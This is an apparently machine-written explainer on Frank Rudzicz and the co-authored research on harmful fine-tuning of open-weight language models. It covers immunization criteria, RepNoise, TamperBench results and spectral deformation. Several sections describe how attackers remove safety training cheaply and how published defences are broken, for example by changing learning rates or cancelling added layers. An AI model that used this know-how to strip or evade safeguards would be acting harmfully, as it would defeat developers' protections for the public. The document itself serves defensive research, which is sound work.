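# Frank Rudzicz on the misuse of open-weight language models

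## Who is Frank Rudzicz, and why does he consider released model weights easy to misuse?

Frank Rudzicz is a computer scientist at Dalhousie University in Halifax, Canada, and a faculty member of the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto. Most of his research deals with speech, language and health care. Since 2024 he has also co-authored papers on the misuse of open-weight language models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download, run and change. Developers train many of these models to refuse harmful requests. The papers start from the observation that anyone who has the weights can remove this behaviour with further training, cheaply and without the developer knowing. Rudzicz has made this argument only with co-authors, which limits how much of it can be attributed to him personally.

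### Career

Rudzicz has a master's degree in engineering from McGill University and a doctorate in computer science from the University of Toronto, according to *Frank Rudzicz*, a profile by CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that appointed him to an AI chair in 2017. His doctoral advisers steered him towards speech recognition for people with cerebral palsy. He recorded their speech, built datasets from the recordings and trained models to connect the sounds they made with the words they intended.

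Rudzicz then turned to dementia. He and his students developed a test that measures more than 1,000 features of a person's voice, replacing a 15-minute paper assessment with a 40-second recording. They founded Winterlight Labs to sell the test, and the British firm Cambridge Cognition bought the company in 2023. Rudzicz moved to Dalhousie University the same year, partly because he thinks it is easier to get medical AI into use in a small province like Nova Scotia than in Ontario. These details come from the university's *Dalhousie’s new Killam Memorial Chair plans to put AI to work* (2025).

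He now directs the Atlantic AI Institute, which Dalhousie launched in August 2026 with about 50 core members. At the launch, he asked whether Atlantic Canada would "merely adopt systems and decisions developed elsewhere" or help to design and govern them, according to Dalhousie University's *Dalhousie launches Atlantic AI Institute to help shape responsible AI* (2026). At a public panel in Halifax in February 2026, he talked about local talent and public education, according to the university's *Dalhousie experts push for AI optimism at Halifax town hall* (2026). The Vector Institute's profile, *Frank Rudzicz*, lists safety among his fields, along with health care and speech, but neither that profile nor CIFAR's mentions open weights.

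### What he has written, and what he has said

Rudzicz reports 329 publications on his website. Only a handful concern open weights, and Domenic Rosati, a researcher at Dalhousie and the Vector Institute, led the main ones.

The argument first appears in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024), published that November in the proceedings of EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. Rudzicz is listed last of its six authors, a position computer scientists often reserve for the senior researcher on a project. *Representation Noising*, from May 2024, presents a concrete defence, again with Rosati as lead author and Rudzicz as a co-author. Both also worked on *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a preprint released in February 2026. Rudzicz also joined the large group behind a 2026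 survey of open technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models.

Rosati, Wehner and Atanasov (2024) posted a summary of the first paper on the forum LessWrong on 6 June 2024. The post has the same title as the paper and might be mistaken for Rudzicz's work, but he did not sign it.

No first-person remark by Rudzicz on open-weight models has turned up. His website lists CBC Radio interviews on 17 and 18 September 2026 by programme name only, and no recording or transcript of either has turned up. His archive of talks, *Talks + Media*, contains no title about open weights between September 2018 and May 2026. Titles are weak evidence, since a talk like "Artificial intelligence and machine learning", which he gave twice to the Royal Canadian Navy in 2024, could have covered open-weight models.

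The closest thing on record to a statement by Rudzicz on this subject is a talk at a workshop on responsible language models in Vancouver on 26 February 2024. Gormely (2024), in *Standardized protocols are key to the responsible deployment of language models*, paraphrases him as worrying that the way developers build language models hinders replication, and as urging "more robust and open practices". This is a point about scientific method, and it would be a stretch to read it as a view for or against releasing weights.

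Rudzicz's view that released weights are easy to misuse is inferred from papers he has co-authored. The inference is fairly safe, since he has co-authored several over two years and continues to raise money for the work. His website lists a 2026 Amazon research award of US$257,710 for "Representation Immunization on Trainium". Trainium is Amazon's chip for training AI models.

### Weights, safety training and fine-tuning

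A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for using them to predict the next piece of a text. Training changes the weights in many small steps, each meant to lower the *loss*, a measure of how far the model's predictions are from the training text. The first round of training, on an enormous body of text, accounts for most of the cost and gives the model most of its knowledge, including information its developer would rather it did not pass on.

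Safety training follows in a much shorter round, where the developer shows the model how to refuse harmful requests or rewards it for refusing them. *Fine-tuning* is the general name for further training of this kind on a small dataset. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own discharge letters so that it writes in the house style. Fine-tuning works with harmful data as well as harmless data, which makes safety training vulnerable, because safety training is itself a kind of fine-tuning and a later round can undo an earlier one. Rosati and colleagues point out that the popular methods for aligning a model work equally well for making it harmful.

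With a closed model such as ChatGPT, users send text to the company's servers and have no access to the weights. The company can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Some companies also sell fine-tuning, but through an interface (an API) that lets them control the process. Publishing the weights ends this control, because each copy runs on its owner's machine and the developer cannot recall it.

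### The Vulnerability Argument

Rosati and colleagues conclude from this that a model is "fundamentally unsafe" if people can easily remove its safeguards, however well it behaves in use. They call this the Vulnerability Argument. Developers therefore ought to test both the model as released and what a person with modest resources could turn it into.

The one-sentence argument depends heavily on the words "easily" and "unsafe". Strong empirical evidence supports "easily", but "unsafe" is harder to judge. A model that has lost its refusals is only as dangerous as what it knows and can do, and losing them may add little danger if a search engine offers the same help (the debate over release calls this added danger the marginal risk). Rosati and colleagues do not try to settle the point. They let the defender decide what counts as harm, and they concede that any such definition is contentious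 and may favour some groups over others. They also cite liability as a motive, since responsibility may depend on what a developer did to restrict later fine-tuning, beyond writing a licence that users can ignore.

The paper then sets out a threat model, the security researcher's term for a statement of who attacks, how, and with what resources. The attacker wants a model that will do what its safety training would have made it refuse; phishing is the example given. The attacker has a dataset D of prompts X with harmful target responses Y, starts from the released parameters θ[0], and takes training steps t up to a budget T. The aim is to find

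θ[t*] = argmin E₍X,Y₎∼D L(M_θ[t](X), Y), with t ≤ T,

in other words the version of the model M whose responses come closest, as measured by the loss L, to the harmful targets. Nothing in the formula is peculiar to harm. Put discharge letters in place of D and it describes the hospital, which is why a defence that simply blocks all further training would have a high price.

The attacker has enough data, but not enough money to train a comparable model from scratch. A defence can therefore succeed without being unbreakable if it raises the number of training steps an attack needs beyond the attacker's budget, T. The paper's four conditions for an "immunized" model build on this idea. An organisation that can pay to train its own model falls outside the framework, and for that case the paper points to compute governance, or control over access to large-scale computing. The paper also leaves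 out attacks that edit the weights directly and attacks that use reinforcement learning.

The framework covers stolen weights as well as published ones. It even covers closed models whose developer sells fine-tuning, although that developer has easier remedies, such as screening the customer's data. In the February 2026 paper, Rosati and colleagues keep the same attacker but exclude anyone who can afford to distil the model, that is, to train a new one to imitate it. They also distinguish two settings, which the 2024 paper does not. In a "safety regime", nobody is attacking, and the aim is to prevent accidental misuse and make the safeguards harder to dislodge. In a "security regime", there are motivated attackers of varying skill and budget, and a measure that withstands careless users may fail against them at once.

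Harmful fine-tuning is easy to confuse with two better-known attacks, jailbreaks and backdoors. A jailbreak is a cleverly written prompt that works on the finished model during use and leaves the weights unchanged. An attacker inserts a backdoor before release by corrupting the training so that the model misbehaves when it meets a secret trigger, which the attacker has to hide from the developer. Harmful fine-tuning changes the weights after release, and the attacker doesn't need to hide it because they are working on a private copy. Rishabh Bhardwaj and Soujanya Poria argued in 2023 that it is also much more efficient than searching for working jailbreaks, which may take months of manual effort. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that stopping harmful fine-tuning would not prevent jailbreaks, and that their scheme assumes models that are already safe in ordinary use, which current ones are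 not.

### How cheap it was

The evidence for "easily" in the 2024 paper comes from experiments in late 2023, on models that are now several generations old. Xianjun Yang and colleagues bypassed the safeguards of eight models using only 100 question-and-answer pairs, and the effect carried over into other languages. Simon Lermen, Pranav Gade and colleagues spent less than $200 to bring refusal rates close to zero in a series of models from Llama 2, Meta's 2023 open-weight family.

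Stanford HAI (2024), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, describes an experiment that needed even less data. Ten harmful examples led both Llama-2-Chat and a closed model, ChatGPT-3.5, to answer most harmful prompts. Several popular, harmless datasets for making a model more responsive to its users also made it noticeably more willing to answer harmful requests. A firm could thus weaken a model's safeguards unintentionally and without noticing.

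The result for the closed model in that experiment means that safety training itself is fragile, whether or not a model's weights are released. Releasing the weights removes a second safeguard, because nobody can then inspect the training data or withdraw the resulting model. All these experiments measured whether a model would answer, not whether its answers helped anyone do harm.

### What people had made by February 2024

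To see what people were doing in practice, Rosati and colleagues searched Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, on 19 February 2024. They found 267 text-generation models for "uncensored", 43 for "toxic" and 21 for "evil", plus another 50 results for two terms that signal sexual content. They took these results as a sign of "strong demand for harmful models".

The count does not support so strong a reading, and most of the reasons are in the paper itself. The search was not exhaustive. Its working definition of harmful was anything a conventional safety-trained model would decline to write, which covers fiction, role-play and research as well as abuse, and the researchers accept that such models can have legitimate uses. They found no model trained explicitly for fraud or other crime. Hugging Face had banned at least one model built for harmful ends, but its guidelines did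 not explicitly forbid most of what the search found.

The seven models that the paper describes individually present a further difficulty. For four of them, it lists no safety training on the original model, so their makers had no safeguard to remove. Only one started from a model that had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and training on human feedback. The paper does count that one, along with another whose original had learned only from vetted text, as a real case of the attack it describes. People plainly wanted models that do not refuse, and many knew how to make them, but a keyword search cannot show how many wanted them in order to hurt somebody.

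### TamperBench

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the findings of 2023 still held after developers had had three years to make safeguards last. The study covers 21 open-weight models and was presented at a data-mining conference in South Korea in August 2026. Rudzicz is not a co-author. The lead authors work at the University of Waterloo in Canada and FAR.AI, a non-profit research group.

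Earlier studies used different attacks and measures, so nobody could compare their results. Hossain and colleagues ran the same nine kinds of tampering against every model, including two that used harmless data to imitate accidents. For each model and attack, a search program tried 40 settings. The researchers kept the one that produced the most harmful answers, as long as the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. This limit matters because tampering can damage a model so badly that it agrees to anything but isn't much help. Without the limit, one model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 59 to 18 per cent on the test.

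They graded the answers with StrongREJECT, a scale from 0 to 1 that reflects whether an answer complies with a harmful request and how specific and convincing it is. Under the most effective attack, all 21 models scored above 0.74. Models of seven to eight billion parameters without special defences scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* calls the 21 models "leading", but none has more than eight billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026. Two larger models also did badly in preliminary tests, though, with one of 32 billion parameters reaching 0.88 and one of 70 billion reaching 0.93. Some of the 21 had few safeguards to remove. The list includes base models, which have not been through the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before anyone tampered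 with it. The study also covers only safeguards that work by refusal, so it does not address models that never learned the dangerous material.

Sirisha Rambhatla, who directs the Waterloo laboratory, said that open-weight models "remain essential to AI research and accountability" and that the weaknesses may not be unique to them. Rambhatla did not conclude that developers should stop publishing weights.

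The most telling results in the work Rudzicz co-authored concern five of the 21 models, all versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against tampering or related attacks. One hardening method, TAR, lowered the worst-case score by 0.12 but made the model much less capable. Before any attack, the hardened model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, against roughly 0.45 for the original. Another method, CRL, kept the model's abilities intact but made almost no difference to the worst-case score (0.87 against 0.88).

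Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three models and found much the same. The defences did better only when the researchers weakened the attack, with at most 64 training steps and harmful material in 2 per cent of the data, and tuned two of the defences against it. Under those conditions, a defence called Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. At full strength, the attack succeeded every time, with scores of 0.82 or more.

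## What does it mean to immunize a model against harmful fine-tuning?

Immunizing a model means changing its weights before release so that harmful fine-tuning fails, or requires more resources than the attacker has, while the model stays useful to everyone else. When Rudzicz and his co-authors began work on the idea in early 2024, researchers had proposed a few defences but had no agreed way to tell whether one worked. A defence might look effective because it had made the model useless, or because its developers had tested it only against attacks using the data they had built it with. The group set out four conditions that a successful defence must meet, and three months later published representation noising (RepNoise), a method intended to meet them.

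### Self-destructing models

The idea of making a published model hard to adapt to a harmful task comes from Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*. They wanted this to be so hard that an adversary "would rather start from scratch". In their method, a simulated attacker repeatedly fine-tunes the model on the harmful task. The training procedure then adjusts the original weights so that this attacker does badly, while maintaining the model's performance on a task the developer wants to preserve.

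They tried this on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using professional biographies in which they had replaced every pronoun with "they". The model had to remain good at identifying a person's profession but become useless for identifying their gender. An attacker who could try 50 combinations of fine-tuning settings did about as well with the blocked model as with a randomly initialised one. A simpler method, which penalises the model for encoding gender but does not rehearse the attack, made no apparent difference. Henderson described the experiment in Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023) as a success "in a constrained setting".

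In *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, Rudzicz and his co-authors give two reasons for preferring the term "immunization" to "self-destructing". Some developers want people to still be able to fine-tune the model for harmless purposes, which Henderson and colleagues had mostly left to future work. A developer may also want the model to keep working after an attack, whereas a self-destructing model becomes useless for everything. The metaphor fits this second aim because an immune patient survives exposure.

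### The four conditions

As in the attacker's formula, M_θ[t] is the original model after t training steps. M\* is the immunized model. The function f measures harmfulness (the score from a toxicity classifier, for example), and g measures capability. The defender chooses a threshold φ, the most harmfulness they will accept.

*Resistance* is the degree to which the defence prevents harmful training. A model has strong resistance if no amount of training on the harmful dataset takes it past the threshold:

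f(M\*_θ[t], D_harmful) ≤ φ, for every t.

The first version of *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, from February 2024, expressed this condition as a limit as t goes to infinity. That was too lenient, because attackers can stop training whenever they like. A model that became harmful at step 50 and was producing nonsense by step 5,000 could satisfy the limit but would fail the published condition.

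Weak resistance lets the model become harmful eventually, provided this takes more steps than the attacker's budget T allows:

min { t : f(M\*_θ[t], D_harmful) > φ } > T.

Weak resistance depends on the attacker, so a model may have it against a hobbyist but not against a company. Strong resistance would hold against anyone who fine-tunes the model in the way the threat model assumes, but it requires a mathematical proof. Rosati and colleagues acknowledged in February 2026 that no existing method came with theoretical guarantees.

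The group recommends setting φ to the harmfulness of the safety-trained model before any attack. A looser standard would require only that the defended model end up less harmful than an undefended one after the same attack. The group accepts this as an early research goal on difficult datasets but doesn't think meeting it should count as a defence.

*Stability* means that immunization leaves the model about as capable as before on some harmless reference data:

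g(M\*_θ[0], D_ref) ≈ g(M_θ[0], D_ref).

Without this condition, a developer could pass off a ruined model as a safe one. The group adds that an immunized model should not become easier to jailbreak or more biased.

*Generalization* is necessary because the defender will almost never have the attacker's data. A defence built with one set of harmful examples, D_harm, should also resist an attack that uses a separate set, D′_harm. In-domain generalization covers new examples of the same kind of harm, such as toxic comments the defender has not seen. Cross-domain generalization is harder. For example, a defence built with toxic comments would have to stop someone from training the model to answer questions about committing crimes. The group calls it an open question how much of this is realistic to expect.

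*Trainability* means that people can still fine-tune the model on a harmless dataset, D_ok, to about the same standard and in about the same number of steps:

min g(M\*_θ[t₁], D_ok) ≈ min g(M_θ[t₂], D_ok), with |t₁ − t₂| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small tolerance and "min" stands for the best result that training reaches. This condition is optional, since a model that nobody can train at all is still protected from harmful training. But much of the value of open weights lies in adapting them. In their LessWrong summary of *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, Rosati, Wehner and Atanasov also expect untrainable models to create social pressure to break the defence, or to release undefended models, for entirely innocent reasons.

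Strong resistance to harmful fine-tuning may be impossible in a model that can still be trained for other purposes. The February 2024 version asks whether this resistance is possible only for "unadaptable models", such as those whose developer has encrypted the weights to prevent any learning. Harmful and harmless fine-tuning use the same procedure, so a defence that blocks only the harmful kind has to rely entirely on differences in the data.

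### A demonstration on Llama 2

An appendix to the paper applies the conditions to Llama-2-7b-chat, a safety-trained model with seven billion parameters. The group took 380 harmful questions with harmful answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset for safety research, and set aside 80 for testing. GPT-4 graded the model's answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful). The original model averaged 1.22, which the group used as the threshold φ.

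The defence was deliberately simple. It trained the model to minimize an "adversarial loss":

L_adv = E₍harmless₎ L − λ · E₍harmful₎ L, with λ = 0.1.

Minimizing this makes the model better at producing its own earlier refusals and worse at predicting the harmful answers. The group then attacked the resulting model with one pass through the 300 training examples, in 75 steps of four examples each.

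After those 75 steps, the immunized model again scored 1.22. This is less impressive than it sounds because GPT-4 judged only whether an answer was harmless, and gibberish counts as harmless. When asked how to clog someone's toilet, the model refused before the attack, gave no answer after 25 steps, and produced strings of unconnected words after 50 and 75. The group had ended up with a self-destructing model, and the published paper describes it that way.

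The group doesn't claim to have shown either strong or weak resistance. Showing strong resistance would require a theoretical argument, while showing weak resistance would require testing a wide range of training methods and settings, with much longer attacks to find the step at which the defence breaks. They also report that learning rates higher than the one they used, which move the weights further at each step, led to harmful behaviour. They conclude that adversarial loss is not a viable baseline for later benchmarks.

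To test stability, the group measured the model's loss on 100 samples of ordinary web text. The loss hardly changed, but the group considers it a poor substitute for a full set of capability tests. The demonstration provides little evidence about generalization, because the 80 test questions came from the same dataset as the other 300, and the defender and the attacker appear to have trained on the same 300 examples, which the group's own definition rules out.

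The model clearly failed on trainability. The group tried to teach it ViGGO, a task of turning sentences about video games into structured data, and it could no longer learn. The appendix is useful mainly as an example of how to apply the conditions, which is all the group intended.

### How RepNoise works

*Representation Noising*, presented at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, argues that safety training is easy to undo because it leaves a model's harmful knowledge in place. Earlier studies had found that the training bypasses this knowledge instead of removing it. The paper's method, RepNoise, tries to remove the knowledge so that an attacker has nothing to recover.

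The conference slides for *Representation Noising* give the aim as "Place parameters such that successful fine-tuning is unlikely". Imagine a landscape in which every point is a possible setting of the weights and the height is the loss on harmful data. Fine-tuning walks downhill from the released weights θ[0] towards a low point θ[t\*], where the model does what the attacker wants. The defender can choose only the starting point. Adapting a formula by Alessandro Achille and colleagues, the group writes the probability of completing the walk as roughly

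p ≈ exp(−[L(θ[t\*]) − L(θ[0])]) · ∫ exp(−∫ ∇L(θ[t]) dt) dθ.

The factor before the integral compares the loss at the start with the loss at the destination. The integral depends on the gradients, or slopes, along the routes between them.

The group then argues that the starting weights with the lowest p are those that minimize I(X; Z), the *mutual information* between a harmful text X and the model's representation of it, Z. A representation here is the set of intermediate values that a layer passes on to the next. Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another, and it is zero if they are unrelated. The model computes its output Y from Z alone, so Y cannot carry more information about X than Z does:

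I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z).

If the representation of a harmful text contained no trace of the text, later layers would have nothing to build a harmful answer from.

This derivation motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works. The group leaves out the randomness of training and sets another term to zero, which they call a strong assumption. The formula as printed also has a sign problem, because the factor before the integral grows when the starting loss rises, but it must shrink for the argument to hold. The group acknowledges in the slides that RepNoise does not find the best minimum of p.

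In practice, RepNoise trains the model to minimize a loss with three terms:

L_RepNoise = ℓ_stability + α · ℓ_noise − β · ℓ_ascent.

The term ℓ_stability is the ordinary loss on harmless answers and preserves the model's general abilities. ℓ_ascent is the loss on harmful answers. The minus sign makes training increase this loss, so the model gets worse at predicting those answers. The adversarial loss from the Llama demonstration has only these two terms. The new term, ℓ_noise, measures how far the representations of harmful text are from random noise, and training reduces that distance. α and β set the relative weight of the terms.

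The training data pairs each harmful question with both a harmful answer and a refusal. RepNoise masks the question and adds noise only to the harmful answer, because a model has to understand a request to refuse it sensibly. It applies both the noise and the ascent terms at every layer.

The group considers this depth essential because adversarial loss mostly changes the last few layers, leaving harmful representations in the earlier ones that an attacker can reuse. To test this, they froze parts of Llama-2-7b-chat while applying RepNoise, then attacked it with 10,000 examples. The harmfulness score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.12 with no layers frozen and 0.13 with layers 20 to 31 frozen. It rose to 0.55 with layers 10 to 20 frozen and to 0.73 with the first ten frozen, about the same as with no defence. Freezing only the last layer raised the score to 0.67, which fits the group's explanation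 less well.

The evidence that RepNoise removes information is weaker. The group trained a simple classifier, or probe, to detect harmful text from the model's internal values. The probe was significantly less accurate on a model treated with an early version of RepNoise. With the version used for the main results, its accuracy was only 0.003 lower than on the original model, which was not a statistically significant difference. The defence may have made harmful information harder to use without removing much of it.

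### The 2024 results

The main experiment attacked Llama-2-7b-chat with 1,000 or 10,000 BeaverTails examples at three learning rates. A classifier trained on human labels scored the answers. The table gives scores for three of the six attacks.

| Defence | Before attack | 1,000 examples, rate 3×10⁻⁵ | 10,000 examples, rate 3×10⁻⁵ | 10,000 examples, rate 8×10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
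| More safety training | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Adversarial loss | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Vaccine (ρ = 1) | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Security Vectors | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

RepNoise was the only defence that held against all six attacks. The next-best defence, Security Vectors, had an advantage because it assumes that the defender controls the fine-tuning, which is impossible once the weights are public. RepNoise also worked when the group trained the model to continue toxic text, with a score of 0.07 after the strongest attack, compared with 0.71 for the undefended model.

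Stability was good on standard tests. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 0.46 to 0.45. But the model fully answered 71 per cent of harmless questions that look dangerous, down from 88 per cent.

The clearest improvement over the earlier demonstration was in trainability. On ViGGO, the immunized model's score rose from 0.20 to 0.83 after fine-tuning, and the original model's rose from 0.19 to 0.83. RepNoise also generalized within BeaverTails. When the group left a category such as violence or privacy out of the defence and then used it for the attack, harmfulness scores stayed at or below 0.14.

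### Stated limits

*Representation Noising* presents the method as fulfilling all four conditions. A few weeks later, the LessWrong summary qualified this with "(somewhat)", and the paper's appendices support the more cautious wording.

Resistance failed when the group raised the learning rate to 3×10⁻⁴, and the score reached 0.74 with the same 10,000 examples. Raising the learning rate takes no extra training steps, so RepNoise did not meet the requirement for weak resistance against this attack. The 10,000-example attack took only 26 minutes, and the group estimated that renting the hardware for a full hour would cost 1.40 Canadian dollars. A second pass through the data at the highest learning rate in the table also broke the defence.

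The defence did not generalize beyond its own dataset. When the group attacked a model immunized with BeaverTails using 100 questions from HEX-PHI, a similar collection of harmful requests, the score rose to 0.74, compared with 0.06 for the same attack with BeaverTails questions. The HEX-PHI attack takes only about 50 steps at the settings they give. Adding other HEX-PHI examples to the defence fixed the problem, but a defender would have to anticipate every such source. Under weak training on toxic text, the model immunized with BeaverTails scored 0.63, worse than the 0.40 for a model with no defence.

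RepNoise was also hard to reproduce reliably. Doubling the learning rate used to build the defence raised the score after the strongest attack in the table from 0.12 to 0.74. Results also varied with the random seed, an arbitrary number that fixes the chance elements of training. The seed used for the main results gave a score of 0.11 after that attack, while two other seeds gave 0.75 and 0.77. Elsewhere, the appendix inconsistently describes one of those two as holding up better. The group left averages over seeds out of the main results because of this sensitivity.

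The method needs paired examples and a model that already has safety training. On the base version of Llama 2, which has none, harmful behaviour came back under attack. RepNoise did, however, produce very low scores on a larger Llama 2 and on four small Qwen models from Alibaba, after the group searched for settings separately for each model. But they found that the lowest scores often came from models whose output had degenerated under attack, as in the Llama demonstration. When asked whether it was all right to steal corn from the roadside, one Qwen model refused before the attack. After 500 steps, it answered that corn "is considered stolen by people who are eating corn".

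## How well does immunization hold against an attacker who has the weights?

Immunization has held up badly so far. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) says that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but that in tests by outside researchers the best defences lasted only "around several hundred steps". Ordinary safety training and most methods for removing knowledge from a model failed within dozens of steps. Rudzicz was the eleventh of 22 authors on the survey, which appeared in a machine-learning journal in March 2026. Rosati, who led the immunization papers, was not an author.

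One figure counts examples and the other counts training steps, which makes the gap look wider than it is. A training step usually processes several examples, so 300 steps of six examples each cover 1,800 examples. Hossain and colleagues cite the same finding with both figures in steps, which overstates the difference. Even so, a defence advertised as lasting for 10,000 examples falls well short if it lasts for 1,800.

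### What a few hundred steps cost

Weak resistance only requires a defence to outlast the number of training steps the attacker can afford, so its value depends on how much a step costs. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps "may only take minutes and cost tens of dollars". If so, almost anyone who can rent a graphics processor can afford thousands of steps, and a defence that lasts several hundred mainly stops people who would have removed the safeguards by accident.

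The survey gives no calculation for this estimate, and a very large model would cost more to train. But the estimate is consistent with the 26-minute attack in the RepNoise experiments.

Counting the steps in one successful run also understates what an attack requires. The attacker may need many runs to find settings that work. Forty attempts at $20 each would cost $800, which might deter a hobbyist but not a criminal business. The attacker also needs harmful training data, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle that is. But only one person has to succeed, because they can post the resulting model for others to download. A defence therefore has to be too expensive for even the best-funded person willing to share the model to break.

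The survey also says that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that defences can at best make this "sufficiently onerous". This nearly rules out strong resistance, which Rudzicz and his co-authors had left open in 2024.

### Tests of RepNoise and TAR

The main outside examination of RepNoise is *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025. It is by Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and colleagues, including Peter Henderson, who led the work on self-destructing models. They used RepNoise and TAR as case studies and showed how easily a test can make a safeguard look more durable than it is. They "caution against over-reliance on such methods in their current state".

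*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) describes tests of TAR against 26 attackers in biosecurity and 24 in chemical security and cybersecurity, most of which trained for 500 steps. TAR withstood a wide range of attacks that defeated earlier safeguards, but it did less well against some that differed from those its developers had simulated while building it.

Rosati and colleagues tested both methods again in their February 2026 paper. In one test, the attacker tried to restore a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, and succeeded if the model answered more than 60 per cent of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly. The other test used harmful questions from BeaverTails, and the attacker succeeded if a classifier judged more than 60 per cent of the answers harmful. The table gives the average number of steps the attacker needed to succeed at the lowest and highest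 learning rates tested.

| Model | Biology, lowest rate | Biology, highest rate | BeaverTails, lowest rate | BeaverTails, highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93 | 10 | 293 | 40 |
| RepNoise | Not within 510 | 33 | Not within 2,597 | 63 |
| TAR | Not within 510 | 66 | Not within 2,597 | 46 |

A researcher who tried only the lowest rate would have concluded that both defences worked. At the highest rate, RepNoise delayed the BeaverTails attack by 23 steps, or fewer than 140 examples. The comparison with the undefended model is rough because the defended models in that test came from their original developers and may have started from a different version of Llama.

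Four of the paper's seven authors, including Rudzicz, had also worked on RepNoise, so this was not an independent test. Their only obvious reason to make RepNoise look bad was that the paper introduces a new method, which looks better against weak competitors. Their result agrees with the outside evidence. Hossain and colleagues left RepNoise out of TamperBench but included Representation Routing, which also disrupts a model's internal representations of harmful material. The model hardened with it failed under the worst attack, as did every other model in the study.

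### Spectral deformation

The February 2026 paper introduces spectral deformation, or SpecDef. Rosati and colleagues consider how a defender could slow the *convergence rate*, which is how quickly training reaches a low loss. One option is to place the model where training gets stuck, but such places are rare and hard to find, and training can often escape them. Another is to move the weights far from any harmful solution. They reject this too, because a pretrained model is already close to most things an attacker might want to teach it, and they cite their own 2024 demonstration among the failures. The remaining option is to increase the *curvature* of the loss, which is how abruptly its slope changes as the weights move.

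High curvature forces training to take small steps, because a large one overshoots. If L is the maximum curvature, the largest safe learning rate is about 1/L. For a simple bowl-shaped loss, the best method that uses only slopes is guaranteed to come within ε of the minimum after

k ≥ √(2L‖θ[0] − θ\*‖² / ε) − 1

steps, where θ\* is the minimum. The number grows with L. Strictly speaking, a larger L only weakens the guarantee and doesn't prove that a particular model will train slowly. The evidence for that comes from experiments.

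A defender can raise the curvature through the weights themselves. Each layer of a model multiplies its input by a matrix W, which stretches the input by different amounts in different directions. These amounts are the matrix's *singular values*, and σ₁ is the largest. Rosati and colleagues prove that

σ₁(H) ≥ σ(A) · σ₁(W) · σ(C) · cos θ₁ · cos θ₂,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature. A and C stand for other parts of the network, and the cosines measure how well the parts line up. Unless one of the other factors is zero, a large enough σ₁(W) makes the curvature as high as the defender likes.

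Enlarging singular values would normally ruin the model. SpecDef avoids this by adding a second layer that cancels the change. It writes the matrix in its standard factored form, W = UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the singular values, and multiplies the largest of them by a factor α to get Σ̃. It then replaces W with two matrices whose product is still W:

W = (UΣΣ̃⁻¹Uᵀ)(UΣ̃Vᵀ).

This hampers training because a small update can greatly change a layer's output. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 3. Replacing it with two layers that multiply by 30,000 and then by 0.0001 leaves the output unchanged. But if a training step adds 0.01 to the second number, the pair multiplies by 303. To avoid such jumps, an attacker must use a learning rate so low that the updates have no effect.

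Rosati and colleagues usually changed the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. Changing ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model took under 15 seconds. Scores on standard tests moved by no more than about one point. With α at 10,000, every attempt to restore an eight-billion-parameter model's biology knowledge wrecked the model within about ten steps. Rosati and colleagues count this as a successful defence, since the attacker wants a working model. Some attacks using BeaverTails still produced a fluent, harmful model at the same setting, and only an α of one million stopped them all.

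Smaller factors can make harmful training faster. A model treated with RepNoise resisted harmful training for 2,597 steps at the lowest learning rate, but for only about 40 with SpecDef added at α = 1,000. SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning as thoroughly as harmful fine-tuning, so it fails on trainability.

### The limit they proved

The same paper proves that SpecDef cannot stop a determined attacker. Under standard assumptions about the network, the only way to raise curvature without limit while preserving the model's output is to change the weight matrices. Rosati and colleagues show that an attacker who knows this can reduce the largest singular value from M to M^(1/k) by training a model about k times larger. If M is one million and k is 3, the value falls to 100. The defender can easily multiply M by a thousand, but the attacker then needs only a few more layers to cancel the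 increase.

They tried this on a model with 360 million parameters, with SpecDef applied to all its layers. Undoing the defence took about four times as many parameters at α = 100,000 and ten times as many at α = 10 million. At the higher setting, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7, and memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes. An ordinary gaming computer could handle that, but the same proportional increase would be a burden for a very large model.

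The theorem gives an upper limit on the effort an attacker needs, and easier attacks may exist. Rosati and colleagues say that SpecDef as published is not secure, because an attacker who inspects the model can find the added layers. They conclude that the method may help prevent accidental misuse. They consider controlling the convergence rate a dead end against motivated attackers and suggest looking at secure hardware and encryption.

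### Apple's lock

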